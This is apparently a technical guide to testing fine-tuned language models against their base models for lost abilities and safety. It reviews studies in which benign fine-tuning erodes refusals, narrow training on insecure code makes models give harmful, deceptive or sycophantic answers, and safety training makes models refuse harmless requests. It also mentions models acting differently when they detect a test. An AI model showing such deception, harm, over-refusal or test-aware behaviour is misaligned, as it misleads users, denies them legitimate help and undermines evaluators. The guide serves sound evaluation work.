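Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B on 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, and tracked how far the weights moved towards a safer and a less safe reference version of each model. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights drifted steadily towards the less safe version and barely moved towards the safer one.

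Safety usually fell most as the drift slowed. When Qwen was trained on Dolly, its safety score fell from about 5 to 4 during the fastest drift, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. Most of the other combinations of model and dataset showed a similar late collapse, so a good result partway through training is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at what fine-tuning examples ask a model to change. They trained three models of three to eight billion parameters and scored their answers to three sets of harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). After training on ordinary Alpaca data, average scores ranged from 1.00 to 1.69, close to the starting level. Average scores ranged from 1.92 to 2.82 after training on a second set of examples, which paired harmless questions that the base model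 had tended to refuse with harmless answers. A content filter flagged no examples in the second set.

The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to answer questions it would have refused, and carries this over to harmful requests. A matched comparison supports this explanation. With the training answers held fixed, the harm score rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as the base model's initial refusal rate on the questions rose from 6% to 88%. The comparison used one model, one seed and questions the researchers had built for it. The closest practical case is probably a company that trains a model to stop refusing legitimate questions about poisons or fraud.

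The low scores for ordinary data are hard to reconcile with the other studies. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of Alpaca and reported average harm rather than the share of requests answered. Either difference could explain some of the gap, but their experiments don't show whether either does.

### When narrow training spreads

Betley and colleagues reported a different danger in 2025. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material.

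One explanation is that training on bad answers leads the model to imitate the kind of author who would write them, and that this imitation carries over to everything it does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers some causal support. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's internal states during training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero.

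The latest follow-up, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. It used 3,202 test items, leaving out those on the subject of the training data, and scored eight behaviours, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If r is how often a model shows a behaviour, the score is

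(r_adapted − r_base) / (1 − r_base)

A model scores 0.4 if it deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards. Average scores across all behaviours ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models had the lowest averages. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, averaged 0.079 overall but 0.425 on deception, so a single safety score would have hidden most of its loss of honesty. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero average may only mean that LoRA changes less of its unusual architecture.

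For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models' scores stayed near zero. Correct domain data are therefore unlikely to cause this kind of broad misbehaviour. Systematically bad answers are a more realistic worry, since even a mathematics dataset of bad answers raised the deception score by an average of 0.31. A company that trains a model on old code with known security holes, or on medical advice that has since proved wrong, should test the model's honesty well outside the company's own field. This includes checking whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user merely doubts it.

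The test should also cover every kind of input the product accepts. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B, a model that accepts images, on 1,500 examples that answered questions about faces with racial stereotypes. These data were harmful, so the study is weak evidence about harmless fine-tuning, but it shows how a test can miss damage. A judge model scored answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, counting the worst of three attempts. With a large LoRA (rank 128), the average was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text alone. With a small one (rank 8), it was 39.1 with images and 1.2 on text, so a text-only test would have found almost no misalignment. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples reduced the rank-128 model's average on questions with images from 70.7 to only 40.8.

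### The opposite fault: refusing legitimate work

A model can also become too cautious, especially when a team adds refusals to the training data to keep it safe. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with between 256 and 2,048 safety examples that contained only a statement of refusal. The model answered at most 3% of harmful requests, however many examples were used. But on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, the share it answered fell from 48% to 16%. When the examples gave only the reason for declining, the model answered 71% to 75% of the XSTest prompts with up to 1,024 examples, and it still answered at most 6% of harmful requests.

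Safety training can also make a model refuse plain harmless requests more often. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an eight-billion-parameter model on manipulative harmful prompts cut the success rate of such prompts on one test from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%, but raised the model's refusal rate on plain harmless prompts from 4.5% to 32–36%.

A test with only harmful prompts can't detect this, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Adding harmless prompts doesn't solve the problem if the results are combined into one overall figure. In an invented example, three models each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

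| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Handled correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 90% |
| B | 80 | 100 | 90% |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90% |

Model A refuses to help a fifth of its legitimate users, and model B helps with a fifth of the harmful requests. A team needs both columns, each with its own limit and the base model's result for comparison.

The harmful and harmless prompts should resemble each other, or the model can do well by reacting to alarming words. For the contract assistant, a harmless prompt might be a question about which clauses protect the company if a supplier pays bribes. The matching harmful prompt might be a request for a clause that disguises a bribe as a consulting fee. The team's retention list has a limit for refusing harmful requests but needs another row for answering legitimate ones.

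Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I can't help" will miss those from a model that has learned to decline in the house style, and will count gibberish as compliance. Cao and colleagues had two judge models sort answers into refusals, deflections (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text. For the LoRA models, the judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases.

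### Defences and their side effects

Most of the training data in these studies would pass a filter for harmful content, so filtering is sensible but doesn't address the main problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead score each example by its likely effect on the weights. They compute the update the example would cause, then measure how much more it points towards the less safe reference model than towards the safer one.

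They ranked the examples in Dolly by this score and trained Qwen3-8B on different groups of 1,000. The model trained on the riskiest group gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of harmful requests, compared with 2.6% for the model trained on the least risky group. Scores computed on the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The drawback is that a team has to build and guard a less safe reference model. The main comparison measured only safety, so a team would also have to check that the low-risk examples still teach the task.

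Mixing safety examples into the training data is easier, but the results vary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making safety examples about 5% of the data was often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Qi and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. When they added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the worst score fell from 31.8% to about 20–22%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning.

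The choice of safety examples can determine whether the mixture helps. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, using either BeaverTails or Aegis, two public safety collections. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers after training on the seven tasks.

| Model | No safety data | Random BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected Aegis |
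|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20.2% | 59.2% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.1% | 50.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 88.3% | 37.8% | 30.0% |

The random BeaverTails examples made every model less safe, probably because some of the dataset's answers are poor. The selection method, DataRx, favours examples whose reference answer is a much clearer refusal than the model's own reply, so the few safety examples allowed cover prompts where the model most needs to improve. Accuracy on the new tasks generally changed by no more than about two points. In a further test with GSM8K, however, refusals of harmless prompts generally rose as safety improved, so a team that adds safety data should expect to adjust the amount by testing on both harmful and harmless prompts.

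A filter outside the model can catch some requests that the adapted model would wrongly answer. Cao and colleagues suggest using their probe as such a filter because a version fitted on the base model still worked after fine-tuning. When the probe read the model's internal states at the end of the request, it missed at most 3% of harmful requests from the collections used to build it. On the base models, it flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from other collections, along with 1% to 6% of harmless prompts written to look harmful. When it read the states just before the answer, it flagged 97% to 99% of those harmful requests but also 47% to 83% of the harmless look-alikes. A team would therefore have to fit and test such a filter on requests like those its own users send, and would need access to the model's internal states. A filter can only block more requests and can't make an overcautious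 model answer, so the team also has to run the harmless prompts through the complete system with the filter on.

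## Testing the adapted model against its base

Once the team has a candidate for release, with any merge, gate or filter already in place, it gives the candidate and the base model the same work. The question is whether the adapted model has lost more of any ability than the retention list allows. A workable procedure has eight steps:

1. Write down the limit, the scoring rule and the number of test items for each capability before anyone sees a score.
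2. Set aside a release test that nobody has used to choose data, settings, prompts or repairs.
3. Set up both models as users would get them, with the same system prompt, search tool and documents.
4. Try a few development items, read the answers, and fix any faults in the test itself.
5. Run both models on every release item with the same prompts and decoding settings, and save every answer.
6. Score both sets of answers in the same way, hiding which model wrote which.
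7. For each capability, count the items lost and gained, and work out how large a drop the data still leave plausible.
8. Have specialists read the losses, then try the model on real requests.

### Keeping the release test apart

NAAIMES suggests dividing the available items into three sets with no overlap: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of items matters more. A team that needs 1,500 items for its release test should reserve those first and tune on the rest.

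Separate validation and test items matter because the best of many settings scores highest partly through luck on the items used to choose it. Joshi and colleagues separated the two for every benchmark except tool use, which had only 97 items. They also found that using all the items for both purposes led to the same broad conclusions. That is reassuring when comparing training methods whose results differ by many points, but luck matters more when the limit is one or two points.

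Similar items should go on the same side of the split. Suppliers reuse their contract templates, so the contract-review team should divide its contracts by supplier. Otherwise, the release test will contain clauses almost identical to ones the team tuned on. If a model fails the release test and the team uses the results to train a better one, those test items have become tuning data, and the team needs new items to test the next candidate.

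### Giving both models the same conditions

Decoding settings include how randomly a model picks each token, how long it may write and how much it reasons first. A difference in any of these between the two models can look like forgetting. NAAIMES says that both models should always be scored the same way, but that identical prompts are not always the fairest choice, because a prompt may suit one model better. The team can first compare the models using the product's prompt for both, to learn what users would notice if one replaced the other. It can then repeat the comparison using the best prompt for each model, to learn whether changing the prompt could recover a loss.

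The program that extracts answers from a model's output can change the score more than the training does. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, reports that changing the extraction rule raised one model's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* found that some models trained for programming put their answers to ordinary questions inside Python code, where an extraction program can miss them.

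A team should therefore record both whether the answer was right and whether the next program could read it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on an instruction-following test fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scorer ignored small differences in format. The strict score is the right one for the contract assistant's JSON files, because the database rejects anything it can't read. The looser score may be more relevant for a summary that a lawyer reads.

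Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) warn in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that a model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The variation comes from rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. A useful control is to run the base model twice and count the items whose answers change. If 4% change, the team should not attribute every change in the adapted model to training.

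Software can handle much of the routine work. NAAIMES recommends frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which send the test items to the models, handle errors and log the results. It also advises evaluators to keep the full answers and record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and exact version of the test code. Its guidance does not cover agents, refusal testing or the interpretation of results, so the contract-review team needs other methods for its tool sessions, harmful prompts and release decision.

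### Testing the version users will get

Companies often quantise a model before deploying it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but changes its answers. Singh describes two 4-bit versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, one made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, both common methods. Their GSM8K scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong.

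Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In five of eight comparisons, using a different sample changed which method scored higher. The team has to test the exact file it will serve, because another file made with the same method may behave differently.

If the adapted model will run in 4 bits and the base model runs in 16, comparing them measures the combined effect of training and compression. That is acceptable for a release decision, since users get both effects. To find the cause of a loss in capability, the team can also compare the two models at full precision.

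NAAIMES lists other faults that can degrade a model in service, including bugs in the serving software and the wrong chat template (the format that marks where each speaker's turn begins). These faults are hard to spot in an average score. For the base model, the team can quickly check for them by comparing a few results with the developer's published scores. An adapted model has no published scores, so the team should compare its scores before and after installation.

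The contract-review team should also keep its search tool and documents fixed while it compares the models, and test again if either changes before release. If it updates the tool in the week it tests the adapted model, it won't know which change caused a wrong answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines search upgrades and counts the queries for which the old search found supporting text and the new one did not.

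### What an unchanged average can hide

A flip is a test item that one model answers correctly and the other does not. Suppose the base model answers 820 of 1,000 items correctly and the adapted model answers 800. The results might break down as follows.

| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 760 | 60 |
| Base model wrong | 40 | 140 |

The adapted model scored two percentage points lower than its base, but the results changed on 100 items. The adapted model failed 60 items that the base had answered correctly and correctly answered 40 that the base had failed. Had there been 50 of each, the score would have stayed the same.

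*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* argues for counting losses and gains separately because knowing about one US president does not make up for forgetting another. The study used 12 public benchmarks to compare nearly 30 models before and after further training. Instruction tuning, for example, produced sizeable gains in mathematics but losses concentrated in culture and general knowledge, which would have cancelled out in an overall average.

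Lucky guesses also produce flips. For questions with k options, the paper estimates the share of items that move from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

where a is accuracy. If the 1,000 items above had four options each, this would be 0.18 × 0.20 / 3, or 1.2%. Corrected forgetting would be 4.8% instead of 6.0%, and corrected gains 2.8% instead of 4.0%. The net drop stays at two points. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently, which is doubtful when one is a modified copy of the other, so it may remove too much.

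Singh measured how common hidden flips are in published results for compressed models. Across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on one task, the median share of items that flipped was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. A fine-tuned model may well flip more items, because fine-tuning, unlike compression, is meant to change a model's behaviour.

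Repeated runs are needed to show which flips between right and wrong answers are lasting. Xu and Wu tested three GPT versions on 900 questions, asking each question 50 times. They called a change reliable if it was statistically significant and the success rate on that question changed by at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the prompts became reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change, so this share is probably higher than it would be on routine work.

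They then picked one run at random for each question and model. Over all the comparisons, these single runs showed 175 losses, of which only 87 were reliable, and missed the other 115 of the 202 reliable losses. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) used a similar design on smaller open models, asking each of 2,000 questions ten times. Xu and Wu report that single runs in that study missed 42% of the reliable changes.

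The 60 lost items in the invented example are therefore useful for estimating the overall drop, but they do not reliably show which capabilities the model has lost. Before adding training data to repair particular losses, a team should rerun those items several times on both models and judge them only by the new runs.

### Whether a drop is within the limit

The test items are a sample of the work the model will do, so the measured drop is only an estimate. Its uncertainty depends on the flips. With b items lost and c gained out of n, the drop is

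d = (b − c) / n = (60 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.020

and its standard error, which measures how much d would typically vary from one sample of items to another, is

√[ ( (b + c)/n − d² ) / n ] = √[ (0.100 − 0.0004) / 1,000 ] ≈ 0.010

or about 1.0 percentage point. A common mistake is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate sets of items, which gives

√[ 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 ] ≈ 0.0175

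or about 1.75 points. The paired figure is smaller because an item that is hard for both models, or easy for both, has no effect on the difference between them. Pairing matters more as the models become more alike. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, calculate that for two models with about 50% accuracy and 10% flips, ignoring it overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

To find the largest plausible drop, the team adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate. This gives a one-sided 95% bound, which the true drop exceeds in only about 5% of such tests:

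2.0 + 1.645 × 1.0 ≈ 3.6 points

If the limit is a drop of three points, the adapted model has not met it. The best estimate is within the limit, but the data are also consistent with a drop of 3.5 points.

Non-inferiority testing checks whether a drop is within a set limit. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains the logic for two models tested on the same data. The starting assumption is that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the data have to rule that out. In the more familiar significance test, the starting assumption is that the models are equally good, so finding no significant difference may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

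In the invented example, the two-sided and one-sided forms of McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, can lead to different conclusions. The test uses only the flips. Its exact two-sided form gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, which is 5.7%. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, so a report could state that the models do not differ significantly. The one-sided form, which Kübler and colleagues recommend because only losses matter here, gives 2.8%, which is evidence that the model got worse. Neither result shows that the drop is under three points.

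A smaller test makes it easier to mistake a non-significant result for evidence that the model kept its capabilities. Suppose that, on a 100-item test, the adapted model fails six items the base model got right and gets four right that the base model failed. The drop is again two points, and McNemar's test finds no significant difference, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is now 7.2 points.

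The team has to keep the limits it set before training. In the example, a team that switched to four points after seeing the data would release the model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, fixed a two-point margin beforehand and kept it for every later comparison of accuracy. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used three points and says it chose them after seeing the data. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

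### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends on the limit L, the share of items that flip f, and the true drop δ:

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / (L − δ)²

The first constant sets the 95% bound, and the second gives the test 80% power, so a model with true drop δ has an 80% chance of passing. For a two-point limit, 10% flips and no true drop, the test needs 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 1,550 items, though other cases can need far more.

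| Limit (points) | True drop (points) | Items that flip | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 690 |
| 2 | 0 | 10% | 1,550 |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 770 |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 6,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 6,200 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% | 4,950 |

Halving the limit quadruples the number of items needed, and so does a true drop of half the limit. A model whose true drop is close to the limit is therefore very hard to show to be within it. If the true drop in the earlier example is two points, the team would need about 6,200 items for an 80% chance of showing that the drop is below three.

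Singh gives typical flip rates for several benchmarks, again for compressed models. MMLU has a 14% flip rate and needs 2,164 items for a two-point margin. GPQA, a very hard science benchmark, has a 4.8% flip rate and needs only 749, so difficulty is a poor guide to how many items a test needs. Singh applies the formula to claims that two models differ by less than the margin in either direction. These item counts give only about 60% power for such claims, because the result must rule out both a larger drop and a larger gain. A retention limit only requires ruling out the drop.

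The calculation shows some problems with the contract-review team's limits. Testing the half-point limit for invalid JSON takes almost 5,000 files, even if only 2% of them flip. The team can easily generate these from old contracts, because a program can check them. The limit of zero for finding English clauses makes the formula divide by zero when the true drop is zero. To pass, the model has to be demonstrably better than the base model, which is reasonable for the task it was trained on. But the team also set a limit of zero for refusing harmful requests, where the model only needs to be no worse. It should replace that limit with a small allowance or an absolute cap on harmful answers. A cap also needs a large test, because a model that answers none of 100 harmful prompts could still have a true rate of about 3%.

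For Portuguese contracts, the limit is three points. With 10% flips, the formula gives a sample size of about 690 clauses, or 69 contracts with ten risky clauses each. But clauses from the same contract share drafting and scan quality, so errors tend to occur in groups. If flips within a contract have a correlation of 0.1, the team needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many clauses, or about 1,300 from 130 contracts. That is more than two months' supply. The methods in *Beyond Point Estimates* are designed for such grouped data.

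Running each item several times reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the model would do on contracts that are not in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalised accuracy. The contract-review team cares about next month's contracts, so it needs generalised accuracy. The paired standard error above is suitable for that, provided the items are a fair sample of the work.

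A team can also save effort by leaving out items that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues show that items on which both models agree add no evidence of a drop, and they cut MMLU-Pro by almost half while keeping most of the flips. But removing items makes the same loss look larger in percentage points, so the result has to be converted back to the full set before it is compared with the team's limit.

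When a team can't get enough test items, Singh advises widening the limit and reporting it, or reporting the difference and its interval without claiming the models are equivalent. For a release, the first option is defensible only if the wider limit is still tolerable for users. A third option is to restrict the product. For example, the contract-review team could release the assistant for English and keep Portuguese on the base model until it has collected more Portuguese contracts.

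### Checking many capabilities at once

If a retention list has 13 capabilities, the team needs 13 results and must compare each with its own limit. How running many tests affects the risk of error depends on what the team does with the results.

Suppose the team releases the model only if it passes every test. If one capability has fallen below its limit, the model has at most about a 5% chance of passing that capability's test, so adding other tests doesn't make a wrong release more likely, but it does make a wrong rejection more likely. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a model that has lost nothing has only a 5.5% chance of passing all 13 (0.8¹³). For an 80% chance overall, each test needs about 98% power, which raises the number of items needed for a two-point limit from about 1,550 to about 3,500. This is a good reason to let only a few capabilities block a release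 and to treat the others as warnings.

Suppose instead that the team runs 13 significance tests to look for losses. With a 5% error rate each, the team has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Holm's correction reduces this risk. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/13, the next with 0.05/12, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The same correction is appropriate for publishing a list of the capabilities a team has shown to be intact.

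*HALT* (2026), a study of when search agents should stop searching, tested six combinations of data and setup against a two-point limit on accuracy loss, using Holm's correction. Five passed. The sixth failed because the interval extended to a drop of 2.6 points, although the measured drop was only 0.9. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, two model sizes had p-values of 0.051 after correction. Results this close to the threshold mainly show that the test was too small.

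Kübler and colleagues also describe ways to combine many benchmarks into one test. In one case, compressing part of a Llama model's working memory and computation lowered its average accuracy by 0.79%. A test that treated the two sets of scores as independent could not distinguish this drop from noise, but the paired test could. A combined test can therefore detect a small general decline, but the team still needs the separate results to find where it occurred.

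### Model judges

Summaries and advice have no single right answer, so many teams use a judge model to grade them. If the judge makes the same random errors with both models, the difference between them will mostly just look smaller. For example, if it fails 5% of good answers and passes 5% of bad ones, a true drop of ten points will look like nine. Errors that favour one model are worse. Fine-tuning often shortens answers, so a judge that scores long answers higher will make the adapted model look worse even if its answers are just as good, while a judge that scores the house style higher will make it look better.

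When the team checks the judge against human grades, it should sample answers from both models and calculate the judge's error separately for each. The judges that Thede and colleagues compared largely agreed with one another, but this is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the judges may share biases.

Human grades can also correct the judge's estimate. NAAIMES mentions prediction-powered inference for this. In its simplest form, the judge grades all the answers and finds, say, a drop of one point. Lawyers then grade the answers to a random sample of the same items, and their grades show a drop two points larger than the judge's on that sample. The corrected estimate is a drop of three points. The correction has its own sampling error, so a small human sample gives a wide confidence interval.

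Judges can change over time too. If a vendor updates the model behind the judge between the base model's test and the adapted model's, the difference in scores will include the effect of the update. The team should fix the judge's version where the vendor allows it, and grade both sets of saved answers in the same session. It can also keep a few hundred answers that people have graded and run the judge on them before every test. If the judge's grades on those answers have changed, the team should regrade the old answers before comparing new scores with old ones.

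### Contamination

A model that has seen the test items in training can score well without having the ability they are meant to test. If the items were in the original training data, both the base and adapted models may score too high, and an apparent loss of ability after adaptation may partly be a loss of memorised answers. If the items were only in the adaptation data, only the adapted model's score benefits. Thirty leaked items in a test of 1,000 could add three points to that score and hide a three-point loss.

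The team can control only the second kind. It should search its training data, including any examples another model wrote, for the test items and close paraphrases of them, and report the score with and without the matches. A model with a web search tool can also find the answers to public benchmarks during the test, so NAAIMES advises turning off internet access unless the task needs it.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for inflated scores on AIME-2025, a public mathematics benchmark, and found no clear evidence of contamination in leading models. Private test items are still safer. NIST has begun to offer tests on data that developers never see, but the first three tasks are in image analysis, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The contract-review team's best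 protection is a set of recent contracts that have never left the company and that it keeps away from everyone who prepares training data.

### Expert review and trials on real requests

A count of flips gives every item equal weight. In the example with 60 losses and 40 gains, the losses might include five missed caps on liability, while most of the gains are better-worded definitions. Lawyers should read all 100 pairs of answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and grade how serious each error is. A second lawyer should grade some of the same pairs, since experts who often disagree about which errors are serious will also disagree about whether the model is ready. The lawyers should also read some pairs in which both answers were scored as correct, because the scoring may have missed the same error in both.

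Even a careful test set leaves out cases that come up in use, such as half-legible scans or a lawyer's question about two contracts at once. Models may also behave differently when the input suggests a test, as NAAIMES warns, and real requests contain no such hints. ARIA, NIST's pilot programme for evaluating language models, combines model testing and deliberate attacks with field tests with human users, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

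A company can begin with a shadow trial, in which the adapted model processes live requests but nobody sees or acts on its answers. The contract-review team could run it for a month alongside the current process and compare its findings with the lawyers'. The team has to block the model from writing to the real database. A shadow trial can't test a full conversation, because the lawyers' follow-up questions respond to the answers they saw, not the adapted model's.

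Next, a few lawyers use the assistant in a limited trial while a colleague independently checks every contract. This can show whether people accept wrong findings too readily, which no offline test measures. The team should set limits for both trials in advance, including which single errors would end them, such as a missed clause that exposes the company to unlimited liability. A month of traffic would include only about 60 Portuguese contracts, and checking the three-point limit takes 130, so a trial without incidents can't make up for a release test that was too small.

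## A worked case: the Thomson legal model

The legal and news publisher Thomson Reuters (2026) announced its language model, Thomson, on 24 August. The company started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters that already followed instructions, and adapted it for legal, tax and news work. The technical report, *Thomson*, gives scores on the same tests for the base model, a version partway through training and the finished model, so readers can check for losses as well as gains.

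### From Qwen to Thomson

The first stage changed how the model answers questions on contested political topics. The team compared the model's internal states on sensitive and neutral prompts, then edited the weights to reduce the difference. They made each edit where they estimated it would least affect other behaviour, then ran a short round of DPO on answers that followed a public constitution for AI. They named the result Snowdon.

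The team next did continual pre-training on 200 billion tokens, split about equally between company documents, synthetic rewrites of those documents, and general text meant to preserve existing abilities. They then merged the trained weights with Snowdon's.

Two rounds of DPO followed. The first covered a broad range of tasks and included "rehearsal" examples in mathematics, science, safety and other languages, to rebuild abilities that the earlier stages had weakened. The second taught the model to plan research, call search tools and keep to its sources. The final stage was reinforcement learning, which started with short tasks and moved on to complete research assignments. The team skipped a separate SFT stage because SFT had caused rapid forgetting. They built a smaller Thomson from Qwen3.6-35B in much the same way, but without the second round of DPO.

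The base model also had habits not worth keeping. On a set of news research tasks, Qwen answered the first step without calling a search tool 81.4% of the time, and a typical such answer cited seven invented web addresses. After the first round of DPO, the model skipped the search 14.0% of the time.

### Two sets of tests

During development, the team tracked forgetting with CapTrack, comparing each new version of the model with an earlier one. To make frequent testing practical, they rated every example in CapTrack's source benchmarks on 16 cognitive dimensions and removed those that closely resembled others, leaving about 10–15%. After the first round of DPO, for instance, multilingual scores had risen by 9.1% in relative terms, while coding and writing scores had each fallen by about 3%.

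The team ran a fuller suite for the final results, and it differs from the development suite most in coding. The development tests involved writing short programs and calling tools, while the final ones involved fixing problems in real software projects and working in a command-line terminal. Outside coding, both suites include MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, and two final tests, FollowBench and XTREME, reuse the development examples. The team could see scores on those examples while choosing between versions, so they don't count as a release test in the strict sense.

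The separation between tuning and test data may be even weaker for the legal tests. To choose the data for the first round of DPO, the team tried many mixtures and kept the one that scored best on in-house tests. Their plots of this search include document processing, classification and contract understanding, which are also categories in the final results. If the test items are the same, the final scores in those categories were measured partly on items used to choose the mixture.

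Thede, Winzeck and Schwarz, three of the CapTrack paper's four authors, also worked on Thomson, which Schwarz led. CapTrack uses public benchmarks, so others can rerun it. But overlapping groups chose what to track, built the model and judged how well it had kept its abilities.

### What rose and what fell

The table gives the final scores, in per cent, for the models with reasoning switched on. Adversarial testing uses misleading, unsafe or privacy-sensitive requests, many of them disguised.

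| Category | Base model | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal (average) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Tax (average) | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| News research | 77.2 | 76.2 | 80.9 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Office and customer-service tasks | 85.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| Writing | 77.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Reasoning | 66.6 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| Languages | 77.6 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
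| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Robustness fell by 6.4 points, more than coding did, and factuality and adversarial testing each fell by about 2.5, although *Thomson* describes coding as the only domain with mild forgetting. The published coding figure for Thomson may also be slightly too low. The model's scores on the two coding tests average 40.8, which does not match that figure, while averaging the two scores does reproduce the published figures for the base model and Snowdon.

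The robustness category combines two legal tests. In one, the model has to notice that a question lacks a necessary fact, such as the jurisdiction. In the other, a user tells the model to rely on a precedent that a later court has overruled. Thomson improved on the missing-fact test, from 52.7 to 57.9, so the loss must come from the overruled-precedent test. If the two tests count equally, the scores on overruled precedents were about 81 for the base model, 33 for Snowdon and 63 for Thomson. A lawyer is likely to care much more about this loss than the one in coding.

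The drop in factuality also probably comes mostly from one test, which uses questions that the supplied documents can't answer. Scores barely changed on the other two tests, which cover short factual questions (54.1 to 54.4) and documents that contradict each other (99.3 to 99.1).

Thomson scored higher than its base model in all ten legal categories. The largest gain, from 70.6 to 85.7, was on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of longer pieces of legal work. The evidence that training also improved abilities outside the target domains is weaker, because it depends heavily on two results.

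The first is the 22-point rise on long documents. Nearly all of it had appeared by Snowdon, after a stage meant to change political answers. The much smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 73.8 on the same tests without any adaptation, so a faulty test run could plausibly explain the large base model's 53.0.

The second is the rise in instruction following. Thomson's score on IFEval, which a program checks, fell from 91.4 to 89.9, so the gain must come from FollowBench, which a judge model grades and which reuses the development examples. Without these two categories, the remaining seven general categories in the technical report average 74.7 for the base model and 74.8 for Thomson. That is still good retention, but hardly an improvement.

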